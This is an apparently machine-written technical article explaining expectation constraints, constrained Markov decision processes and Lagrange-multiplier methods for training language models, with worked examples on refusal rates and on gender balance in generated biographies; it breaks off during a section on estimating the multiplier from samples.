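# Expectation constraints on output features in the training of language models

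## Stating a behavioural requirement as an average

An expectation constraint is a requirement on the average of some measurable property of a language model's outputs. Developers often have requirements that can't be checked from a single answer, such as that the model rarely refuses harmless requests, or that the people in its stories are women as often as men. To train for such a requirement, a developer chooses a function that assigns a number to each answer and sets a target for the average. Training then makes the model as good at its task as possible while keeping the average on target.

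Researchers used this kind of constraint on classifiers before applying it to text. The simplest example in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) is a classifier that must label at least 80% of examples positive. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied the same kind of requirement to the output of a language model.

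### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this in the terms of reinforcement learning: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Below, π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy π. A reward r(x, y) is a number for how good the response is, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable.

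Reward alone is a poor guide. When Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on nothing but a reward for satisfying a requirement, it soon satisfied the requirement with text that repeated phrases like "high quality performance" over and over. Developers therefore keep a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training, and penalise drift away from it. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence:

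KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π

It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π favours responses to which the reference model gives little probability.

Work in this field repeatedly refers to two training methods. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as sampling several responses to the same prompt and scoring each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's mean, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without the loop of sampling and scoring.

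### Features and the three forms of constraint

A feature φ(x, y) is any function that assigns a number to an output, or to a prompt and output together. The length of the response is a feature; so is the score that a safety classifier gives it. An indicator feature takes only two values, 1 if a stated behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. The expectation of a feature is its average over prompts and over the responses that the policy samples:

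E φ = average of φ(x, y), with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x)

Here D is a distribution of prompts. For an indicator feature, the expectation is the rate of the behaviour. Training changes π but not D, so the choice of D is part of the requirement, and the same model can have a very different average under another D. Developers estimate the expectation by drawing prompts from D, sampling responses and taking the mean of the feature.

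An expectation constraint then has one of three forms:

- equality: E φ = m
- one-sided limit: E φ ≤ d
- band: l ≤ E φ ≤ u

When the feature is an indicator, the developer can turn an "at least" requirement into an "at most" requirement by inverting the indicator. For example, "φ at least 99% of the time" becomes "1 − φ at most 1% of the time". Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) do this for video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

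An equality constraint is equivalent to a lower and an upper limit set at the same value. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) write it this way in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* and allow a small slack on each side, which turns the equality into a narrow band. Some slack is hard to avoid when the average comes from a sample. A model that writes about women with probability one half will produce exactly 500 biographies of women in a batch of 1,000 only about 2.5% of the time. Cotter and colleagues recommend a margin between the two limits because it also makes the optimisation easier.

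### Four requirements translated

| Requirement | Feature φ | Prompts D | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of generated biographies are of women | 1 if the subject is a woman, otherwise 0 | Requests for a biography that leave the subject open | E φ = 0.5 |
| The model refuses at most 2% of harmless requests | 1 if the response is a refusal, otherwise 0 | Harmless requests | E φ ≤ 0.02 |
| The model refuses at least 99% of harmful requests | 1 if the response is a refusal, otherwise 0 | Harmful requests | E φ ≥ 0.99 |
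| Average length lies between 300 and 500 tokens | Number of tokens in the response | A sample of everything users ask | 300 ≤ E φ ≤ 500 |

The biography requirement comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia biographies and found that it wrote about women only around 7% of the time. Their model wrote without a prompt, but a chatbot's developer has to decide which requests count towards the average. A request for the life of Marie Curie fixes the subject. If D is full of requests for the lives of famous men, the model can reach one half only by overrepresenting women in its other responses or by getting people's sex wrong.

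The two refusal requirements use the same feature but push its average in opposite directions, to at least 99% on harmful requests and at most 2% on harmless ones, so a model can't meet both by always refusing or never refusing. Which requirement applies depends only on the prompt, so somebody has to sort harmful from harmless requests before training, and any sorting mistakes become part of the constraint. If 3% of the "harmless" pool is actually harmful, a model that behaves perfectly will refuse that 3% and break the 2% limit.

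The length requirement limits only the average, so a model can meet it by answering half its prompts in 10 tokens and the other half in 790, for an average of 400. This freedom can be useful. *LACONIC* (2026), a method for training models to meet a token budget, limits the average across all prompts so that the model can use more tokens on olympiad mathematics than on simple arithmetic. A developer who wants most individual answers to be between 300 and 500 tokens needs a different feature, an indicator that is 1 when the length falls in that range and 0 otherwise, with a target such as E φ ≥ 0.95.

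### Rates on a subset of prompts

The table gives each refusal requirement its own pool of prompts. When a training batch mixes harmless and harmful requests, the developer needs a rate on part of the batch. Let h(x) be 1 if the prompt is harmless and 0 otherwise. "The model refuses at most a share d of harmless requests" is then

E[h·φ] / E[h] ≤ d

The left side is a ratio of two expectations, which is not itself an expectation. But E[h], the share of harmless prompts, is positive and does not depend on the policy, so both sides can be multiplied by it and the terms collected:

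E[h·(φ − d)] ≤ 0

This is an ordinary one-sided limit on a new feature, h·(φ − d), with a target of zero. For d = 0.02, the new feature is 0.98 when the model refuses a harmless request, −0.02 when it answers one, and 0 on every harmful request, so 49 answers balance one refusal. In a batch of 1,000 prompts of which 600 are harmless, 12 refusals of harmless requests bring the sum to exactly zero. With 15 such refusals, a rate of 2.5% on harmless requests, the sum is 3 and the batch average is 0.003, which violates the limit.

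The excess of half a percentage point appears as 0.003 rather than 0.005 because the rearranged average multiplies it by the subset's share of the prompts. A large violation in a small subset can therefore look negligible. If harmful requests make up 1% of a batch, a model that refuses 89% of them instead of 99% misses the rearranged constraint by only 0.001, so a slack of that size would allow this failure.

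Agarwal and colleagues define fairness using conditional averages like these. For instance, they compare the rate at which a classifier approves applicants from one group with its overall approval rate. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the scheme to more than two classes and to several fairness constraints at once. Agarwal and colleagues require that the event defining the subset not depend on the classifier. Selecting harmless requests meets this condition because whether a request is harmless is fixed before the model responds.

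The requirement that at most 10% of the model's refusals fall on harmless requests applies instead to a subset that training changes, the requests the model refused. It can still be rearranged as E[φ·(h − 0.1)] ≤ 0, and Cotter and colleagues handle the precision of a classifier (the share of its positive labels that are correct) in the same way. They warn, however, that the size of a violation in the rearranged form does not translate directly into precision, and that it is not straightforward to work out how well the constraint will carry over to new data. A cruder problem is that a model can satisfy the constraint by never refusing, which makes the left side zero.

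### When an average binds every output

Khalifa and colleagues introduce their method with two indicator features. One is 1 if a text is about sports, with a target average of 1; the other is 1 if a text mentions a female character, with a target average of 0.5. The notation is the same for both, but the first target requires every text to be about sports, while the second requires only that half of the texts mention a female character.

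If an indicator φ is 1 for on-topic texts and 0 for off-topic ones, its average is E φ = 1 − P(φ = 0), which equals 1 only if the probability of an off-topic text is zero. Other texts cannot compensate for an off-topic one, because φ never exceeds 1. The same holds for an indicator with a target of 0, and for any feature whose target is the largest or smallest value it can take. If the target is instead 0.5 for an indicator of whether a text has a female character, a text without one is as acceptable as a text with one, so a grader who sees a single output cannot tell whether the model meets the requirement.

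A requirement that must hold for each output, prompt or training example separately is a pointwise constraint. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026), in *Everywhere Learning*, define it formally as a loss that stays under its limit with probability one over the data distribution, in contrast to a loss whose average stays under the limit. It is worth asking each time what the "point" is. A model can meet "at most 2% of harmless requests" by refusing every harmless request on 2% of attempts, or by always refusing one request in fifty and never the rest. An average over prompts treats the two alike; a limit that applies to each prompt separately allows only the even spread. (What this can conceal is the subject of a later section.)

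The form of a requirement doesn't show whether it applies to an average or to each response. In *ScopeIF*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train models to follow instructions such as "exactly five sentences" or "80 to 120 words". These are an equality and an interval, like the requirements above, but each response has to satisfy them by itself.

Setting a target of 1 also does not guarantee that training reaches it. Across 17 experiments with pointwise requirements, Khalifa and colleagues found that the average was still below 100% and rising when they stopped training. They remark that 100% is trivial for a model that is allowed to repeat one compliant sentence forever. It is harder to reach 100% while staying close to the reference model.

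### A result or a price

The common alternative to a constraint is to add the feature to the reward with a fixed weight, so that training maximises r(x, y) + w·φ(x, y), where w is positive for a bonus and negative for a penalty. *CARL* (2026), a method for training language models to plan under constraints, uses this form. Its reward is the task reward plus α times a reward for attention to the constraints, where α sets the weight of the second term.

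A constraint lets the developer state the required rate directly. A weight instead sets how much reward is worth giving up for one more unit of φ, and the rate follows from that choice. In the biographies example, if the model gets a bonus for every biography of a woman, with no KL penalty and no other difference in reward, the best policy writes only about women. If biographies of men otherwise earn a little more, the best policy writes only about men until the bonus exceeds the difference, and then only about women. When the bonus exactly equals the difference, all mixtures score the same, so no weight makes an even split the only best policy.

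A KL penalty softens this, because training then aims at a whole distribution of outputs rather than the single best one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) accordingly treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of matching a distribution. Some weight will now give 50%, but the developer has to search for it, because it depends on where the reference model started, the strength of the KL penalty and the scale of the reward.

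Finding suitable penalty weights can take many training runs. Roy and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty weight. With only the marker requirement, many weights worked. With two requirements, two of 49 training runs produced an agent that met both and still did its task well, and with all three, none of 343 did. A finer grid might have found weights that worked, but even with seven values per weight, each added requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, report a milder case, in which at least half the parameters of a neural network had to be zero. They needed seven training runs before a fixed penalty gave a satisfactory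 result.

Cotter and colleagues point out that a constraint keeps its meaning however many others are added, whereas penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways. A 2% limit on refusals is still a 2% limit after the developer adds one on length, and anyone can check afterwards whether the model meets it. Ramirez and colleagues emphasise that a developer who raises the limit to 4% has visibly relaxed the requirement, while one who lowers a penalty weight may appear only to be tuning a setting.

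The usual way to train under a constraint, described in the next section, still multiplies the feature by a weight, but adjusts that weight during training until the average meets its target. A constraint is not always the better description of what a developer wants. Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints only when requirements are not negotiable, and accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better. For example, a 2% limit on refusals misrepresents the preferences of a developer who would gladly accept 3% in exchange for a much more helpful model.

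## Constrained decision processes and Lagrange multipliers

The standard model of decisions under limits on averages is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studies a controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and looks for the policy that minimises one cost while the others stay within limits. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability for each possible next state. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d on its expected total. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as:

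maximise E[Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. In one example, a self-driving delivery vehicle follows preferred routes but has limited fuel. A problem with several requirements has a separate cost and limit for each.

### From tokens to whole responses

In text generation, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is certain: it is just the old text with the new token at the end. Most behavioural requirements concern the finished response, which a classifier or reward model scores once. Reward and cost are then zero at every step but the last, and without discounting (γ = 1) the two sums reduce to single scores, r(x, y) and c(x, y). This is the problem of the previous section, with the cost as the feature:

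maximise E r(x, y) subject to E c(x, y) ≤ d

Discounting would distort the constraint. With γ = 0.99, a cost scored at the 500th token counts for less than 1% of its value, so a model could meet the limit by writing longer responses. Costs that build up token by token, such as one unit per token, also fit the whole-response form, because their sum is a feature of the response. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) calls this a one-stage control problem, with prompts as the contexts and complete responses as the actions.

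An agent that uses tools or talks with a user over several turns needs the full CMDP. The model does not choose what a tool or a user sends back, so the next state is no longer certain. Its actions also affect which situations it encounters later, whereas in the one-stage problem the distribution of prompts stays fixed. A limit per response can therefore be very different from a limit per session. If an agent deletes a file in 2% of its responses, independently each time, it will delete at least one in about a third of 20-response sessions.

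### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

Every constraint can be written as E h ≥ 0, where h(x, y) is the margin by which a response stays inside the limit. For an upper limit d on c, h = d − c, and for a lower limit l on a feature φ, h = φ − l. (In the previous section, h marked harmless prompts.)

Let J(π) = E r − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) be the usual training objective, where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The Lagrangian adds the average margin, multiplied by a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

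L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ·E h

With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and λ·h stands for the sum of the products. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r + λ·h, so a developer can use the same training methods as before. After a round of training, the developer estimates the average margin and changes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ − η·E h)

Here η is a step size. If the behaviour exceeds its limit, E h is negative and λ rises, which increases the penalty on the behaviour in the next round. If the behaviour is inside the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule with the margin averaged over the actions taken since the last update.

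The rule is gradient descent on the dual function g(λ), which is the largest value of L for a given λ. For any policy that meets the constraint, λ·E h is zero or positive, so L is at least as large as J. Therefore, for every λ, g(λ) is at least P*, the largest value of J among the policies that meet the constraint. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound, and D* is the minimum. The difference D* − P* is called the duality gap, and strong duality holds when it is zero.

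The dual problem is much easier than the original. It has only one unknown per constraint, and g is convex however complicated the model is, because it is a maximum of functions linear in λ. The slope of g at λ is the average margin, E h, of the policy that maximises L there, so measuring E h is enough to tell which way to move λ.

### A budget of 30%

Suppose there is one prompt and two possible responses. Response A has reward 1 and cost 1, and response B has reward 0 and cost 0. The average cost may not exceed 0.3. If p is the probability of A, the best permitted policy has p = 0.3 and earns an average reward of 0.3.

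Without a KL penalty the Lagrangian is

L = p − λ·(p − 0.3) = (1 − λ)·p + 0.3λ

As with the fixed bonus for biographies of women, the best policy always gives the same response, except at a tie. It always gives A when λ is below 1 and always gives B when λ is above 1, while at λ = 1 all values of p are tied. The dual function has its minimum at λ = 1, where it equals 0.3, the same as the best permitted reward. The duality gap is therefore zero and the multiplier is correct, but it does not determine the policy.

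The update rule doesn't guarantee a checkpoint with a 30% rate either. A round in which the model always gives A raises λ by 0.7η, and a round in which it always gives B lowers λ by 0.3η. For λ to stay near 1, the model has to give A in three of every ten rounds. The rate of A averaged over training is then 30%, but the rate at every checkpoint is 0% or 100%.

### The exponential tilt

A KL penalty removes the tie. For one prompt and a fixed λ, write s = r + λ·h for the combined reward. Training maximises

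E[s] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β·E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − s/β]

Now define a new policy by multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(s/β) and dividing by their sum Z(x), so that they add up to one:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) + λ·h(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

Since log π_ref + s/β equals log π_λ + log Z(x), substitution gives

E[s] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ)

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_λ and negative otherwise. The best policy for a given λ is therefore π_λ, an exponential tilt of the reference model, and the dual function is β times the average of log Z(x) over prompts. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measure trained networks against the ideal given by the formula for π_λ.

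In the two-response example, with a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the tilt is

p / (1 − p) = exp((1 − λ)/β)

Setting p = 0.3 and β = 0.1 gives (1 − λ)/0.1 = log(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.847, so λ ≈ 1.085. The update rule now converges to this value. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.3, and using the optimal policy for each λ, the first five updates raise λ to 0.21, 0.42, 0.63, 0.83 and 0.99. After nine updates, λ is 1.084 and the probability of A is 30.2%.

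Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive how the average cost changes with the multiplier λ. Raising λ never increases the cost, so a developer can find the right λ by binary search. The cost falls at a rate equal to its variance under the tilted policy, averaged over prompts and divided by β. In the example, this rate is 0.21/0.1 = 2.1, so raising λ by 0.01 lowers the share of A by about two percentage points. With β = 0.01, the same increase would lower the share of A from 30% to 14%. A weaker KL penalty therefore requires a more exact multiplier, and with no penalty the example returns to the tie at λ = 1.

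The formula applies to complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues caution that it gives no easy rule for choosing the next token, because the exact next-token probability depends on every possible continuation. Methods that tilt one token at a time therefore approximate the constrained policy.

### Matching a rate without a reward

Sometimes the developer is happy with the reference model apart from one rate. There is then no reward to maximise, and the problem is to reach the target with the least drift:

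minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E φ = m

The same derivation with r = 0 and β = 1 gives π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp(λ·φ(x, y)). If φ is an indicator and there is only one prompt, the exponential factor multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e^λ and changes nothing else, so two biographies of women keep the same probability relative to each other.

Suppose the reference model writes about women 7.4% of the time, close to the rate that Khalifa and colleagues found in their biographies. The odds are 0.074/0.926, or about 1 to 12.5. A target of 50% requires even odds, so e^λ must be about 12.5 and λ ≈ 2.53. The drift is

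KL = 0.5·log(0.5/0.074) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.926) ≈ 0.65 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. If the target is instead a band of 40% to 60%, the permitted policy with the least drift has a rate of 40%, because drift increases with every point above 7.4%. This rate needs λ ≈ 2.12 and produces a drift of 0.41 nats, about a third less than an even split. Unless the reference model is already inside the band, the solution lies on the edge nearest to it, so a developer who sets a band hoping to land in the middle will be disappointed.

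A band consists of two one-sided limits, so it has two multipliers, both at least zero. The lower limit's multiplier pushes the rate up, the upper limit's pushes it down, and the tilt uses the first minus the second. At 40%, the lower limit has a multiplier of 2.12 and the upper limit, which is still 20 points away, has a multiplier of 0. This follows from complementary slackness, which says that λ·E h = 0 for every constraint at the solution, so either the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero. If the reference rate had been 80%, the solution would be at 60%, with a multiplier of 0.98 on the upper limit and 0 on the lower one. With a reference rate of 50%, both multipliers would be zero.

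An equality constraint needs only one multiplier, which may have either sign. It is positive when the reference model's rate is below the target and must be raised (λ = 2.53 from 7.4%), and negative when the rate is above the target and must be lowered (λ = −1.39 from 80%). The update rule for an equality therefore omits the max(0, ·).

At the solution, the multiplier also equals the rate at which the best achievable value changes as the target moves. At a target of 50%, where the multiplier is 2.53, raising the target by one percentage point worsens that value by about 0.025 nats (0.01 × 2.53). In the two-response example, raising the cost budget from 0.30 to 0.31 would improve the objective by about 0.011. A large multiplier thus indicates that tightening the requirement slightly would worsen the objective substantially.

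With many prompts, one λ applies to all of them, and only the average has to reach the target. Suppose the 7.4% comes from two equally common kinds of prompt, one with a base rate of 1% and one with 13.8%. A tilt with λ ≈ 3.21 brings the average to 50%, with the first kind at 20% and the second at 80%. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee concerns the average over the prompt distribution and does not hold for each prompt or response, or under a change of distribution.

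### Strong duality and strict feasibility

If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the one-stage problem is convex. An equal mixture of two policies has average rewards and margins exactly halfway between theirs, and a KL divergence no higher than the average of theirs. Strong duality then holds if some policy strictly satisfies every constraint, a condition called strict feasibility or Slater's condition. Zhang and colleagues prove that under this condition the duality gap is zero and the best constrained policy is the exponential tilt at the optimal multiplier.

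The margin by which a policy can satisfy the constraint also limits the size of the multiplier. If some policy π̃ satisfies the constraint with an average margin of ρ > 0, then the dual function at the optimal λ is at least J(π̃) + λ·ρ. By strong duality, the dual function there equals P*, so λ ≤ (P* − J(π̃))/ρ. In the two-response example with the KL penalty, the policy that always gives B has a margin of 0.3, so λ is at most 1.20, which is not far above its true value of 1.085.

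A target at the end of a feature's range leaves no room. Moving the biographies from 7.4% to 99% takes a multiplier of 7.1, and 99.9% takes 9.4. No finite multiplier gives 100%, though the drift levels off at only 2.6 nats. Chittepu and colleagues search for λ below a fixed ceiling partly because the dual function may have no minimum at a finite λ. For a minimum average score, Latham and Moharrami offer a test of strict feasibility: pick the response with the highest estimated score for each prompt, and check whether the average clears the minimum by more than the estimation error. (Constraints that no policy can meet come up under targets and tolerances.)

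The full CMDP isn't convex in the policy, because an action affects which states come later and so how much later actions matter. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that strong duality still holds, given bounded rewards and strict feasibility. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. The objective and constraints are linear in these shares, and any mixture of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable. The problem therefore becomes a linear program, the same reduction Altman used for finite state spaces.

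### What changes with a neural network

Training adjusts a network's weights rather than the probabilities of responses, and averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. A network may also be unable to represent some mixtures of the policies it can represent. In the example without a KL penalty, suppose the network can represent only two policies, always A and always B. Always A exceeds the budget, so the best permitted reward is 0. The dual value is still 0.3, because one of those two policies already maximised L for every multiplier. The duality gap is now 0.3, and no multiplier can close it.

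Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, explain that without strong duality, the best network for a fixed weighted sum of objectives can violate the requirements or perform badly. Classical learning theory guarantees that the weighted sum carries over to new data, but not that each requirement does. They therefore compare the network's dual problem with the ideal problem over all functions, rather than with the best network. They show that solving the dual problem gives nearly optimal solutions to the ideal problem, up to an error that depends on how rich the network is and how strict the constraints are. Under their definition, this error reduces performance but leaves the constraints satisfied, up to sampling error. They also show that constrained learning needs about as many samples as unconstrained learning.

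*The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) bounds the difference between the network's dual value and the ideal value by (1 + ‖λ‖₁)·L·ε plus a sampling term, where ε measures how closely the network can approximate any function in the class, L is a constant, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers. The sampling term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extends strong duality to non-convex losses, as long as the optimization is over functions rather than network weights.

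For language models, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind. If D_net and P_net are the dual value and the best permitted value when the policy has to be a network, then

0 ≤ D_net − P_net ≤ (M + β + M·‖λ‖₁)·ν

M is the largest absolute value of any reward or margin, and the multipliers come from a slightly tightened version of the constraints. The most important quantity is the representation gap, ν. For every possible policy, some setting of the weights must come within ν of it on every prompt, in both response probabilities and KL divergence from the reference model. With M = 1, β = 0.1, multipliers that sum to 1.1 and ν = 0.01, the duality gap is at most 0.022.

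This is reassuring only if ν is small. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should be, because very large networks can approximate any function and because alignment keeps a model close to its reference. Neither argument gives a value of ν for a particular model. A small duality gap also doesn't guarantee that the trained policy meets its constraints equally closely. Their bound on the constraint error grows with the square root of ν, so representing policies 100 times more accurately makes the guarantee only ten times tighter. That is less favourable than Chamon and Ribeiro's result, in which the representation error affects only performance. The theorems also assume that training finds the best possible weights for each multiplier, which nobody can check for a large model.

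Paternain and colleagues give a bound for the full CMDP in which the representation error is divided by 1 − γ, because small errors in a policy affect every later state. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the error by 100. Long agent sessions therefore need a more accurate policy for the same guarantee. Paternain and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulated agent that must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When an exact path-finding algorithm computed the best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap almost vanished. It shrank more slowly with a single step of policy training per update. When they merged neighbouring positions so that the policy could not distinguish them, the gap grew, and with the coarsest merging the agent never learned a successful policy.

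### Why the updates oscillate

Dual descent fully optimizes the policy for the current multiplier before changing the multiplier. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, so many primal-dual methods take a small policy step and a small multiplier step together. Updating both together tends to produce cycles. Suppose the model refuses too many harmless requests. The multiplier rises as long as the refusal rate is above its limit, so it peaks when the rate falls to the limit. The policy then keeps reducing refusals well past the limit, and the rate starts to climb again only after the multiplier has fallen a long way.

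Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show the problem with the function x·y, where one update raises it by changing x and the other lowers it by changing y. In its simplest form, with step size α:

x ← x + α·y and y ← y − α·x, both computed from the old values

The solution is x = y = 0, but each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the point (x, y) circles the solution once in about 63 steps and ends up 37% further away. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

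A KL penalty dampens the cycles, but only slightly when β is small. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, let the model's only parameter be the log-odds of A and use the same step size for both updates. At a step size of 0.1, the cycles near the solution last about 300 updates, and each is 22% smaller than the one before. At step sizes above about 0.48, the cycles grow. Li and colleagues explain that the penalty does not give a general guarantee because it makes the Lagrangian curved in the policy but leaves it linear in the multiplier. The standard theorems therefore cover the average over all updates, not the final model.

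One remedy is to use that average. It has to be an average of policies, because averaging the weights gives a different model. A developer can, for example, store many checkpoints and pick one at random for each response. Chamon and Ribeiro note that many earlier guarantees for constrained learning held only for such randomised solutions. Li and colleagues object that developers deploy the last model that training produces.

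Dual descent avoids the cycles by removing the lag, provided the step size is moderate. In the two-response example it converges for any η below about 0.95. Zhang and colleagues use it for language models, though in their experiments, which a later section describes, one epoch of training takes the place of a full maximisation. A cheaper variant computes the optimal multiplier in advance from the formula for the tilt and then trains the network once. It relies on the network being able to reach the ideal policy for that multiplier. (How to estimate λ from samples comes up in the section on biographies.)

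Li and colleagues propose a third approach, optimistic updates. Each round begins with a trial step for the policy and the multiplier, based on the predictions from the round before. The method then returns to the starting point and takes the real step, updating the policy against the predicted multiplier and the multiplier against the predicted policy. The multiplier therefore responds to the policy's predicted behaviour as well as its current behaviour. For x·y with α = 0.1, if each real step uses the slopes at a trial point one step ahead, the distance from the solution shrinks by 0.5% per step, whereas the plain method increases it by 0.5%.

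Li and colleagues prove that when the policy can be any distribution, optimistic updates make the last iterate converge to the optimal solution instead of rotating around it. The proof assumes strict feasibility, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response nonzero probability. For policies represented by a network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on estimation error and on how well the network can represent the policy.

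### Is a multiplier only a weight?

A sceptic could say that the Lagrangian method ends up with a reward of the form r + λ·h, which is a weighted sum like any other, and this is largely right. Paternain and colleagues conclude from strong duality that varying the weights gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the limits. If training uses a KL penalty and the policy can be any distribution, a developer who knew the final λ could use it as a fixed weight from the start and get the same policy.

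The developer doesn't know the correct multiplier in advance, and, like any fixed weight, it depends on the reference model. A multiplier of 2.53 takes a model from 7.4% to 50%, but it would take a model that starts at 20% to 76%. The second model needs a multiplier of 1.39 to reach 50%.

In some problems, no fixed weight works. In the example without a KL penalty, the only candidate was λ = 1, which makes every policy equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a less artificial example, in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

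Now the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward for each step in a region. If the rewards are higher in the regions than at the base, the agent does best to stay in one region forever. If both are lower, it returns to the base every other step, so it spends at most half its time in the two regions instead of the required two thirds. If all three rewards are equal, every policy earns the same. Strong duality holds here too, so a zero duality gap does not guarantee that training will find the right policy.

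Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by continuing to update the multipliers while the agent runs, and by training the policy to take their current values as an input. When the agent has neglected one region, that region's multiplier rises and the agent goes there. The multiplier therefore records past shortfalls, which a fixed weight can't do. They prove that the agent's behaviour over time meets the constraints with probability one, and that its reward is close to the best possible, with a gap that shrinks as the step size does.

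The sceptic has a stronger case when a language model is trained with a KL penalty and then frozen. The multiplier no longer changes, so nothing corrects the average if users send prompts unlike those used in training. Chittepu and colleagues set λ on a small sample of prompts and warn that this value may be inaccurate when the prompts the model receives in use differ from the sample.

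## Case 1: fixing the proportions in generated biographies

The problem of reaching a target average with the least change to an existing distribution is older than language modelling. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the maximum entropy principle, under which someone who knows only some averages of a distribution should choose the highest-entropy distribution with those averages, because it assumes the least beyond them. If the rolls of a die average 4.5 instead of 3.5, for example, the principle makes each number about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower number, so a six comes up 35% of the time and a one 5%. Khalifa and colleagues point out that this is the least-drift problem of the previous section with a uniform distribution as the reference model.

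Ronald Rosenfeld, Stanley Chen and Xiaojin Zhu applied the idea to text in 2001 with whole-sentence exponential language models, which reweight the sentences of a conventional language model so that the averages of chosen sentence features match those in a corpus. Other researchers constrained averages to make up for missing labels. Gideon Mann and Andrew McCallum developed generalized expectation criteria, which penalise a classifier when its average prediction on unlabelled data departs from a stated proportion, for example that 90% of documents containing the word "puck" are about hockey. Posterior regularization, from Kuzman Ganchev and colleagues, constrains the averages of a model's predictions about hidden variables. It can require that the predicted parts of speech in a sentence include at least one verb on average.

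These targets described what the modeller believed about real data, whereas Khalifa and colleagues chose targets that their data did not meet. They tested their method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, after training it further on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Women are the subjects of about 18.6% of the biographies in English Wikipedia, but only 7.4% of those the model generated. The model's figure comes from a feature that counts pronouns, and the section on the choice of features discusses its errors. GDC first finds the multiplier λ and then trains the model.

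### Stage one: estimating λ from samples

The model writes without a prompt, so y stands for the whole text. Let P(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(λ·φ(y)) be the tilted distribution before normalisation, Z the sum of P over all texts, and p = P/Z the distribution that GDC aims for. With several features, λ·φ is a sum with one multiplier per feature. The first stage uses self-normalised importance sampling:

1. Sample N texts from the reference model. Khalifa and colleagues used N = 20,000.
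2. Give each text y_j the weight w_j = exp(λ·φ(y_j)).
3. Estimate the average of φ under p as the weighted mean, Σ w_j·φ(y_j) / Σ w_j.
4. Adjust λ by gradient descent on the squared distance between this estimate and the target, and return to step 2 until the distance is small enough.

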